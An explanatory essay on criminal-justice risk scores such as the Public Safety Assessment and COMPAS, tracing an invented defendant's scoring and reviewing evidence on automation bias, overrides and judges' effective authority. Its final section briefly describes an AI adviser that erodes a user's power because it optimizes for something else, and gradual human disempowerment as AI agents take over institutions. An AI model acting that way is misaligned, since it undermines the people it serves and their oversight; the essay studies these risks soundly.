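# Whether humans keep final authority when risk scores enter criminal justice

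## Risk scores in criminal justice and who formally decides

A risk score in criminal justice is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something a court or agency wants to prevent, most often committing a new offense or missing a court date. Judges see these scores when they set bail and pass sentence, prison staff when they classify prisoners, parole boards when they consider release, and police when they decide how closely to protect a victim. Close to two-thirds of the jurisdictions in a 2019 survey used a risk assessment tool in pretrial release decisions, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a program that helps American courts adopt such tools.

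In nearly all of these settings, the law gives the final decision to a person, who may depart from the score. How much this right matters in practice is an open question. Officials might use it often or rarely, well or badly, and they might use it less as the score becomes a routine part of the paperwork. The answer depends partly on how much other people have already decided before the official chooses.

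### What an actuarial tool is

An actuarial tool, or risk assessment tool, is a fixed statistical formula that turns recorded facts about a person, called risk factors, into a score for a future event such as a new arrest. *Assessing Risk* (2019), a *Judicature* article on sentencing, defines a risk factor as anything that correlates with the outcome and precedes it, whether or not it is a cause. To build a tool, developers search the records of many past cases for facts associated with later arrests or missed hearings, and give each fact a weight. The result is usually a short checklist. One widely used pretrial tool has nine items, though the one in Washington, D.C., has 43.

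In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded facts, U is what the judge can see but the file lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner that has little to do with risk. Judges' access to U is the reason for letting them depart from a score, even though avoiding ε is much of the reason for having one.

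Most of these tools are also far simpler than modern machine learning, in which software searches through many candidate formulas and keeps the one that makes the smallest errors on past data. The result can combine many decision trees that no one could work through by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in use for crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Evidence that the newer methods predict crime better is mixed, perhaps because the inputs are so few (age, record, pending charges, employment) that there is little hidden pattern to find.

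### One defendant, from record to decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example to trace step by step because its makers publish how it assigns points. The tool, developed by Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, gives a judge three results: a score for the risk of failing to appear in court and another for the risk of a new arrest, both from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest for violence.

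Daniel, an invented defendant, is 24, and police have arrested him for theft. He was already awaiting trial on another charge and has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanor (a less serious offense), which brought no jail time. Last year he missed a hearing, and the court issued a warrant. He tells the pretrial staff that he was in the hospital on the day of the hearing.

Staff start with Daniel's record. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), they may use only official data, not anything the defendant reports about himself. His hospital stay doesn't change the count of failures, though staff can mention it to the judge. If he had missed a single session that covered two separate cases, staff would have had to count two failures.

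Software then does the addition. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error. With the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Daniel's record gives these points (a dash means that the scale does not use the fact):

| Daniel's record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
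|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No prior sentence of 14 days or more | – | 0 | – |
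| **Total points** | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | No flag |

The steps are coarse. Two years younger, Daniel would have had two more points on the middle scale and a score of 5.

A decision matrix, a table set by policy, converts Daniel's scores into a recommended action, such as release or detention. In the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), a pair of fours leads to Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) puts the same pair at monitoring level 2, with one phone call and one meeting a month. The two states treat Daniel similarly, but although they use the same formula to calculate scores, their policies lead to different recommendations for people with higher scores.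 In New Jersey, a six on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" if the law allows detention for the charge. In Montana, a six leads at most to Level 3, which is still release, with two check-ins a month.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* assigns the writing of the matrix to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, pretrial staff and police. It leaves detention out of the matrix because statutes determine who is eligible for it. New Jersey included detention in its matrix, and a 2022 state law now requires staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, whatever the score (New Jersey Judiciary, 2022).

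A cutoff can also depend on how many people a state wants to keep out of prison. Virginia has a tool that classifies some people convicted of drug and property crimes as low-risk and recommends them for a sentence other than prison. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state set the cutoff at the score that would keep 25 percent of the eligible group out of prison if judges always followed the recommendation. Someone just above the cutoff is "higher risk" partly because of that target.

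The judge decides last. Without the missed hearing, Daniel would have scored 3 on both scales, which means Level 1 in Montana, with reminders and no check-ins, and monitoring level 1 in New Jersey. No one earlier in the process could adjust for his hospital stay, because the developers had fixed the weights, the staff had to count the warrant, and the policy team had written the table with a typical person in mind. Montana's rules let the judge deviate because of circumstances in the case, so the judge can act on the hospital stay if someone mentions it and the judge believes it.

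### Other tools and the decisions they feed

COMPAS, a commercial product of the American company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), informs bail and sentencing decisions. Its maker discloses little about the formula, but in the Loomis case Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consult it at sentencing. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest a weighted sum similar in kind to the PSA. The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) dates from the 1990s and is among the most common tools in the world for sentencing and probation. In Catalonia, prison staff score prisoners with RisCanvi, and the results influence classification, leave and parole. Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again after she has reported him, and to set her level of protection. The Louisiana prison system uses TIGER to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and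 the scores affect parole.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually grade these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots, for every possible cutoff, the share of rearrested people the tool would flag against the share of arrest-free people it would wrongly flag. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

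*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, covered 11 studies available by the end of 2018. It reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. On the usual scale, set out in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, 0.64 to 0.70 is "good" and 0.71 or higher is "excellent." These labels make the tools sound more accurate than they are, since a tool with an AUC of 0.71 that compares a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not will still rank the wrong person as higher risk about 29 times in 100.

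Local results can be weaker. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 New Mexico felony cases. In South Dakota, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports that the failure-to-appear score did not separate people at higher and lower risk of missing court, and that both scores worked less well for Native American defendants than for white ones. Police tools perform about as well as pretrial ones. Ryland and colleagues' *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (2025) pooled 29 studies and found an AUC of 0.67 overall and 0.64 for partner violence. AUCs were higher in studies led by a tool's own developers.

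An AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, but it doesn't give a probability for Daniel. That requires outcome rates for people with his score, which the Montana Judicial Branch prints on its matrix, using cases that closed between 2023 and 2025. Among people with his score of 4 for new arrest, 62 percent stayed arrest-free, and among people with his score of 4 for failure to appear, 70 percent came to court. Daniel is more likely than not to do each, but the chance that he does both could well be below half. The score doesn't show whether he will be among those who stay arrest-free. Even at 6, the top of the scale, 46 percent did.

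Violence is even harder to predict because it is rare. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the share of released defendants arrested for a new violent crime before trial typically ranges from under 1 percent to 3 percent. Suppose the rate is 3 percent and the PSA flags a quarter of defendants for violence. Even if every violent arrest came from the flagged group, which no tool achieves, 88 of every 100 flagged people would not be arrested for a violent crime before trial.

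The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that once promoted risk assessment tools, called in 2020 for their abolition and described their output as "very weak guesses about the future." Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the tools should be compared with a judge who has a few minutes to skim a file. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared the two directly, supports them, finding that the tools predicted significantly better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more cautious. They read the comparisons with human prediction as mixed, because experiments leave out much of what a judge would know and court data cannot show what detained people would have done if released.

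Both sides could be partly right. If the formula beats unaided judgment on average, a judge who departs from it freely will probably predict worse. But a formula this rough is wrong about a great many individuals, and an official who knows a fact like Daniel's hospital stay may well be able to spot one of those errors.

### Advisory scores, overrides and two kinds of authority

American states have made these tools advisory rather than mandatory or even presumptive, as *Assessing Risk* notes of sentencing. In its explanatory leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the Arnold Foundation promises that the final decision "will always be made by a judge." Exceptions are few, but they include Louisiana's use of TIGER in parole.

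An override is a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, as when the judge gives Daniel Level 1 where the matrix has Level 2. Some agencies also use the word when an official changes the score itself, for instance by moving a person from medium to high risk. The PSA does not allow this second kind, since staff may correct a mistake in the record but may not adjust the result. In *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024) distinguish harsher departures from milder ones, which they call "underrides." It is simpler to call both overrides and state the direction.

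An override rate, the share of cases with an override, also means little unless one knows whose recommendation was overridden. Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 cases in a large county in the southeastern United States where the matrix, like Montana's, had no option to detain. Pretrial staff could still recommend detention themselves, and did so in 78 percent of cases. A judge who released someone against that advice was overriding the staff, but may have been following the matrix.

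Nominal authority is the legal right to make the final decision, which the judge in Daniel's case has whatever happens at the hearing. Effective authority is the ability to change the outcome in practice, for reasons that bear on the case. It requires someone to mention the hospital, time to listen, and a judge who feels free to make an exception. The official advice on exceptions is mixed. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research wants judges to weigh a defendant's circumstances, but it also wants courts to limit the kinds of situations that justify a departure, so that exceptions do not overwhelm the rule. A judge who signs the Level 2 order without hearing about the hospital still has the legal power to do otherwise. So does a judge who picks Level 1 because it is late and the form is shorter, but that judge has changed the outcome for a reason unrelated to Daniel.

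## Why final authority might erode and how to tell

A judge can keep the legal power to depart from a score and slowly stop using it, without anyone having decided that this should happen. The erosion argument is the claim that risk scores tend to bring this about. It has four premises:

1. Officials lean on scores more than the accuracy of the scores warrants.
2. Their reliance grows with habit, workload and fear of blame.
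3. Courts and agencies then make departures costlier.
4. The legal right to depart survives, and its survival hides the change.

No single work contains the whole argument. The claims about individual officials come mostly from psychologists who studied pilots and doctors, and the claim about institutions comes from criminologists and legal scholars. The claim that people can keep a formal right without being able to use it in practice comes from recent writing on AI. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a judge may distrust the score but follow it anyway, because departing from it means filling in a form and getting a call from the chief judge. The psychology of automation doesn't explain that judge's loss of authority, and a training course on the limits of algorithms would not help.

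### Leaning too hard on automated advice

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation when other available information should have led to a different decision. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Either could happen in Daniel's case. The judge might never ask why he missed his hearing, since the score sheet has no line for reasons. Or staff might mention the hospital, and the judge might believe them but still order Level 2 only because the matrix lists Level 2.

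Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, a related problem in which people stop checking a machine because other tasks compete for their attention. They found both in experts and novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also appeared in teams. If courts are similar, printing a warning about the score's limits or adding a second official will do little.

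The effect was large in an experiment with radiologists. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

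No court score gets ten visible successes in a row, because rearrests take months to show up and detained people can't show whether the score was right about them. A judge also can't tell by looking carefully whether Daniel will be arrested in the spring, whereas a careful reader can find the correct category for a mammogram. This makes it hard to say how much reliance is too much. If a formula predicts better on average than unaided judgment, following it will often be sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, makes the general point that deference is not in itself a problem or a sign that someone has lost power. What matters is whether it leads to harms such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not the person's own. So a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't establish the first premise. Establishing it requires cases in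 which officials had a fact that should have changed their decision but didn't.

### Habit, workload and blame

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for attention. This fits a bail court, where a judge may have a few minutes for each file. The evidence on habit is less clear. PSQH's health care article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, reports that people rely on technology less as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. But it also reports that growing familiarity with the technology can make them less alert, until clinicians doubt their instincts and accept wrong information.

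In a courthouse, these two effects would fall on different judges. A judge who set bail for twenty years before the tool arrived can weigh its score against their own practiced judgment, while one appointed last year has never decided a case without a score. Authority could then erode as experienced judges retire, even if no individual judge changes.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how reliance on an adviser grows. In the model, an adviser's influence can change over time because advice given now can affect how much the person depends on the adviser later. The paper compares this with economists' models of habit formation and of customers who find it costly to switch suppliers. The mathematics shows that such a feedback loop is possible, but data would be needed to determine how strong it is in a courtroom.

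Fear of blame could lead even an unbiased judge to defer to a risk score. If a judge releases a man who scored 6 and he commits a robbery, a reporter can print the score next to the judge's name. If the judge detains a man who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody will ever know. Judges faced this imbalance long before risk scores, but a high score adds a written warning to the file. Releasing someone against the score's advice becomes risky for the judge, while detaining someone against it carries little risk. If fear of blame drives reliance on scores, lenient overrides should therefore become rarer while harsh ones continue. With fewer high-scoring people released, the court also learns less about which of them would have done well, and it needs that evidence to justify later exceptions. A low score has the opposite effect because a nervous judge can cite it to defend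 a release.

### How institutions make exceptions expensive

In a 1992 article, the criminologists Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon described a "new penology," in which officials manage groups of people sorted by how dangerous they are, instead of diagnosing or punishing individuals. They later called this approach actuarial justice. In such a system, the main question about Daniel is which group he belongs to and what supervision that group gets, and a judge who wants to discuss his hospital stay is delaying the process. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, stresses that Feeley and Simon offered the idea as a grid for analyzing changes in the language, techniques and aims of punishment. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for, but it doesn't measure how far any particular court has moved toward actuarial justice.

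*From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) gives a longer history. By 1970 every American state and the federal government had indeterminate sentencing, under which prisoners became eligible for parole after about a third of the maximum term and parole boards decided when to release them. By the end of the century nearly every state had constrained the discretion of judges and parole boards in some way, and many had abolished their boards. Over the same period the statistical tools came to use fewer facts, dropping family, neighborhood and social background and keeping the current offense and the criminal record. Daniel's nine-item checklist is a result of this change.

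This history fits the erosion argument less neatly than it first seems to, partly because Harcourt does not describe statistics displacing an earlier age of attentive individual judgment. The reformers of the early 1900s who wanted punishment to fit the individual already wanted to predict crime, and they relied on expert judgment mainly because agencies lacked the money for anything else. Some had working statistical models by the early 1930s. Legislatures also imposed much of the later constraint on discretion openly, and partly for a good reason, since critics argued that discretion masked racial discrimination. Harcourt only asks whether better prediction helped shift the theory of punishment from individual treatment toward incapacitation, meaning imprisonment to prevent further crimes. In his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, he went further and argued that actuarial methods distort people's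 sense of just punishment.

The argument that final authority will erode depends on a less visible process than a sentencing statute, and each step in it could have a decent justification. A rule that judges must explain overrides in writing helps the appeals court, and a supervisor who tracks override rates wants similar defendants to get similar treatment. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises limits on acceptable reasons, which protect the rule, and Virginia can reach its target for keeping people out of prison only if judges mostly comply. With all of these in place, a judge might need half an hour to disagree with the score but only a signature to agree. This is one form of normalization, in which a score becomes a routine and unquestioned part of a decision, or spreads to decisions it was not built for.

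### A right that outlives its use

Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose influence over institutions in small steps, without any sudden seizure of power, as automated systems take over the work of running them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve human interests partly because of explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to run them. Those people can refuse, stall or make allowances. A government that wants to jail its critics, for example, needs police officers to arrest them and judges to convict them. If AI systems do more of this work, the state needs less human cooperation and people lose the protection that came with it, even if the constitution stays the same.

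Law is a good example because no statute fits every case, so the people who apply it use their discretion. Kulveit and colleagues count this discretion among the things that keep a state in line with its citizens' interests, and they warn that humans can remain nominally sovereign after losing real control. They regard rules that require human oversight as a stopgap. Their argument does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own or trying to gain power.

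*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human civilization or human control over it, describes a similar outcome. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, yet together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives, until people keep formal authority but no longer have effective influence. The analysis uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Risk scores are far from that point, since a legislature can abolish a bail tool in a single session. They are evidence about an earlier stage, when courtroom practice begins to differ from a right that exists on paper.

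Judges' right to depart from a risk score makes it harder to notice when they are unlikely to use it. An agency can answer a complaint about the tool by pointing to the judge's signature, and an appeals court that finds the judge was free to depart from the score has less reason to ask whether the judge was ever likely to do so.

### Why officials might keep their own judgment

The rival account begins with algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in 2015 with experiments in which people could bet on forecasts from a formula or a human. People who had watched the formula perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because mistakes made them lose confidence in the formula faster than in the human. Parasuraman and Riley had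 already described both failures in 1997, calling excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it when it would help "disuse". They also found that large differences between people make it hard to predict who will do which.

Judges who release people with high risk scores will often see the warnings prove wrong. In Montana, 46 percent of people with the highest new-arrest score stayed arrest-free. Judges also have unusual protection if they ignore a score. American federal judges hold office for life, and administrators usually cannot fire a state judge for overriding scores too often. Many state judges face voters, but those voters have probably never heard of the matrix and will care about what the defendant did after release. Many judges will also be attached to their own judgment, because other people valued it in the careers that led them to the bench.

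Elections can make judges less independent. An elected judge might overrule a recommendation to release because an election is near, or might follow a high score for the same reason. Police officers and prison staff have even less protection, since they answer to supervisors who can include override rates in performance reviews. If discretion depends on independence, we should find that judges depart from scores considerably more than these staff do.

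Some officials may fit neither account. *Michael is better than Mehmet* also considers selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm when it agrees with what they already believe about a group and ignore it otherwise. A judge who accepts high scores for Native American defendants but overrides them for white defendants has effective control and uses it badly, though the judge's overall override rate might look ordinary.

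### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what will happen after a court adopts a tool:

| | If authority is eroding | If officials keep their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate over time | Falls, although the tool, the law and the mix of cases stay the same | Stays level, or rises as officials see the tool make mistakes |
| Quality of overrides | Officials miss errors that they had the facts to catch, and lenient overrides disappear first | Overrides stay common, and are good if they rest on facts outside the file and poor if they rest on distrust |
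| When the tool changes | Decisions follow the new recommendations | Decisions stay where they were, and the override rate changes instead |

A low override rate in the first month isn't evidence of erosion, because the judges may agree with the tool. The trend matters more, but even a falling rate has other explanations. Suppose Montana's officials notice that judges keep giving people like Daniel Level 1 and rewrite that cell of the matrix to match. Overrides will fall because the judges have influenced the tool.

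Lenient overrides are easier to evaluate than harsh ones. In Montana, 62 percent of people with Daniel's new-arrest score stayed arrest-free. Suppose judges there give 100 people with this score milder conditions than the matrix recommends. If 75 of them stay arrest-free, the judges probably saw something that the file lacked. If 62 do, the judges picked out good risks no better than a random draw would have, and if 50 do, they did worse. The comparison is imperfect because milder conditions may themselves affect whether people get arrested. When a harsh override ends in detention, there is often no outcome to compare. Judges can also have good reasons for an override that have nothing to do with prediction. A judge might spare someone weekly check-ins because they would make him lose his job, without thinking him any less likely to miss court.

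For the same reason, finding that most overrides are harsh is only weak evidence about whether officials keep final authority. The pattern could come from timid officials who depart from the score only in the direction nobody will blame them for, or from confident elected judges who have decided to be tough.

How judges respond to a change in the tool can be more revealing. Suppose a policy team moves a cutoff so that the recommendation for 100 of every 1,000 people changes from "release" to "detain," and judges had been releasing all 100. If the judges now detain them all, the override rate stays the same even though 100 decisions have changed. If they keep releasing them all, the override rate rises by 10 percentage points even though no decision has changed. The best changes to study are those that give judges no new information about risk. When developers reweight a tool because new data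 show that an old missed hearing matters less than they thought, a judge who follows the new score may just be learning from the evidence. But when a state moves a cutoff because its prisons are full, the change gives a judge no new evidence about how dangerous anyone is.

### Two courts with the same override rate

Two hypothetical courts each decide 1,000 cases with the same tool. For simplicity, their only options are release and detention. In each court, judges depart from the tool's recommendation in 280 cases, an override rate of 28 percent. A reporter comparing the two rates would conclude that the courts' judges were equally independent.

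The tool's influence is the number of decisions that differ from what the same official would have decided without it. Suppose that the judges in Court A, working without the tool, would have matched its recommendation in 700 cases anyway, while those in Court B would have matched it in only 400:

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the tool | 720 | 720 |
| Override rate | 28% | 28% |
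| Matches if judges had worked unaided | 700 | 400 |
| Net influence of the tool | 20 | 320 |

The tool brought Court A's decisions closer to its recommendations by 20 cases and Court B's by 320. These figures are net because a tool can also lead a judge to depart from its recommendation. Montana's matrix recommends release even for someone with a score of 6, but a judge who would have released that person might see the 6 and detain them instead. Let *a* be the number of decisions the tool turned into matches and *b* the number it turned into departures. The net influence is *a* − *b*, whereas the total number of changed decisions is *a* + *b*. In Court A, that total could be as low as 20 (if *a* is 20 and *b* is 0) or as high as 580 (if *a* is 300 and *b* is 280). In Court B, it lies between 320 and 880. Because the ranges overlap, we can't conclude even from the net figures that the tool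 changed more decisions in Court B.

Courts don't record the 700 or the 400, but researchers can estimate them from decisions made before the tool arrived, from judges who by chance don't receive the score, or by asking officials to write down a decision before they see it. Normalization can make the last two methods unreliable. After ten years, Court B's judges may have learned to weigh missed hearings and pending charges much as the tool does. Without seeing the score, they might now match it in 700 cases out of 1,000. The measured net influence would be only 20, the same as in Court A, even though the tool had changed how Court B's judges think. These judges might even resist a new version of the tool and appear independent when they were actually defending the old one. Records from before adoption are the best protection against this mistake, although crime, law and the judges also change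 over the years.

### Four tests of effective authority

Since no single number is enough, four tests together give a fairer picture of whether an official has effective authority:

1. *Officials can depart.* The law has to allow it, and so does the working day. Someone has to be able to mention the hospital, the judge needs a few minutes to listen, and an exception must not cost so much that no sensible person would make one.
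2. *They do depart.* These tools are rough enough that an agency with no overrides in 1,000 cases has probably stopped looking for errors. There is no correct rate, however, and the two courts show why a rate needs an estimate of the unaided decisions beside it.
3. *They depart for good reasons.* The reason should bear on the case. It might be a fact that the file lacks, or a consideration that the tool was never built to weigh, such as a child at home. A late hour or a dislike of computers doesn't count, and neither does the defendant's race.
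4. *They control the tool's inputs and thresholds.* Whoever decides that a recent missed hearing is worth two points, or that a pair of fours means Level 2, has shaped thousands of cases before a judge sees one of them.

Judges' influence over the tool and their willingness to override it don't always go together. Judges who helped write the matrix may rarely depart from it because it already reflects their views, and it would be odd to call them powerless. Other judges may override freely and well but have no say over the tool. They can override it in Daniel's case, but it will still give the same two points to the next defendant who missed court because he was in the hospital.

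Officials can also control inputs and thresholds as a group, even when no individual official does. A trial judge cannot rewrite the matrix during a hearing, and probably should not be able to. It matters more whether judges who keep seeing the same error can get it fixed.

### From checklists to general AI systems

Risk scores are an old and simple form of automation, so it isn't clear how much they reveal about AI systems that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks. They may understate the danger. The Public Safety Assessment gives a judge two numbers and a flag, but it cannot answer the judge's doubts or learn which kinds of argument persuade the judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias more likely, but its survey of the research found no direct test of this. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences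 of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes a randomized study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. The bias therefore occurs with conversational systems, though the study doesn't show that it is stronger there than with a checklist. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* analyzes a danger that a fixed formula doesn't pose, in which an AI adviser that only answers questions could erode the user's power to act because it is optimizing for something else.

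Courts are also an unusually favorable place for human authority. Hearings are often public, a defense lawyer can object, and a higher court can reverse the result. Courts also don't lose customers to faster courts. Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies heavily on that kind of competition, because firms and states that keep people involved in decisions may fall behind those that don't. If judges keep final authority over a checklist under these conditions, that is only weak evidence that people would keep it in a claims office with a capable AI system and a backlog.

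Another objection is that checklists make the danger look too large, because a general AI system could take Daniel's hospital records into account and leave judges with fewer errors to correct. Overrides might then fall because the advice had improved. *Who's in Charge?* supports part of this, since it does not treat deference as harmful in itself. But it also describes how teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone while the values in their output drift away from human ones. Even with better facts about Daniel, someone would still have to decide how great a risk of a missed hearing justifies restricting his freedom.

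A deeper objection is that a judge who defers to a checklist loses power to other people, who chose the points and wrote the matrix. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its measure of human influence has a related gap, because it doesn't specify how that influence is distributed among people. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their mechanism starts when institutions stop needing human judgment in individual cases, whoever designed the replacement. That seems right for the judge, but the designer still matters to citizens. They can find the people who wrote a matrix and demand that they change it, but if a system learned its weights from data, there may be nobody who chose them and can explain why.

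*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios bring in society to improve on purely technological accounts of AI risk, but do not explain in enough detail how the social part works. Evidence from courts and prisons can supply some of that detail for one kind of institution. For newer systems, the evidence so far is mostly testimony. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on the literature and on interviews with 14 experts in security, investigations and AI safety. They report that as AI agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. This is close to the premise about habit, but Bollinger and colleagues have not tested their framework against real incidents.

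People might also lose the ability to take the authority back. A state that drops its bail tool can return to the old kind of hearing only if it still has judges and staff who know how to run one. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that disuse destroys this ability, because institutions that bypass human judgment lose the people who could exercise it. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. Those figures come from stylized equations that are not based on data, so they are not forecasts for any real institution. A court could get better evidence about its own judges by withholding the score in a random sample of cases every year and checking whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

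## Experiments that give people risk scores

Experiments can show what judges would have decided without a risk score, which court records don't. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which decision-makers see the score. If decisions with and without the score differ by more than chance would explain, the score caused the difference. Most of these experiments use volunteers and written descriptions of past defendants, but one took place in real bail hearings in Wisconsin.

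### Lay people predicting new offenses

In the usual laboratory task, participants read a short profile of a past defendant, including facts such as age, charge and criminal record, and estimate whether that person reoffended. Researchers then check the estimates against what happened. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, workers recruited online did better than COMPAS. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that these workers learned the true outcome after every prediction, which does not happen when courts use the tools. When later researchers removed this feedback, people working unaided did worse than the algorithm.

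In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to estimate how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants saw a statistical tool's prediction before answering. They predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the tool alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the tool's. The tool's predictions raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

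This may be selective adherence, and it means a human decision-maker can add a racial gap that is not in the formula. The participants had full authority over their answers, and some of the harm came from how they used that authority.

A second team found that machine advice had less influence. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave lay participants real cases from the COMPAS data and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. The advice changed only about 7 percent of predictions, mostly toward no new offense. Participants followed the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct answers or told after each case whether the machine had been right.

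That last result matters for the erosion argument, whose third premise is that courts and agencies discourage departures from the score. In this experiment, people mostly kept their own view until someone rewarded agreement. But the 7 percent figure counts only changed answers, so it misses smaller shifts in opinion. Someone who goes from thinking a new offense is 30 percent likely to thinking it is 45 percent likely will still answer "no."

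Neither experiment can show automation bias in the strict sense, because participants saw only a thin profile and had no better information to weigh against the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* comes closer to showing it. In its two experiments, participants reached verdicts from witness testimony with help from an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. When the assessment was wrong, participants who gave their verdict before seeing it stayed closer to the testimony than those who saw it first. Correct advice seemed to help in the first experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the second, which had more participants and a finer scale. A court could apply this finding by having judges write down a provisional decision before they look at the score.

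### Giving risk more weight

A bail decision requires more than a prediction. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has about a 40 percent chance of a new arrest, but releases him because he would lose his job if jailed. Seeing a printed risk score might not change the judge's estimate at all, but it might lead the judge to give the job less weight.

Green and Chen tested for this in a later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They had 2,140 lay participants make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. In the pretrial setting, participants who saw a risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan setting, the assessment made participants more cautious, which cut the aid they granted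 by 8.3 percent. These changes worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

The effects are modest, and the participants did not have to deal with angry victims or crowded jails. But the finding shows a weakness in the usual way of checking whether officials use scores well. If a judge predicts better but also starts to treat risk as nearly the only thing that matters, a study of accuracy will show only the improvement.

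Judges, too, can use risk assessments unevenly. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a defendant in a written case, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment lowered the chance of a jail or prison sentence from about 60 percent to 44 percent for the better-off defendant, but raised it from about 46 percent to 61 percent for the poorer one. One possible explanation is that judges who saw no assessment treated poverty as a reason for mercy, while those who saw one treated poverty as another sign of risk.

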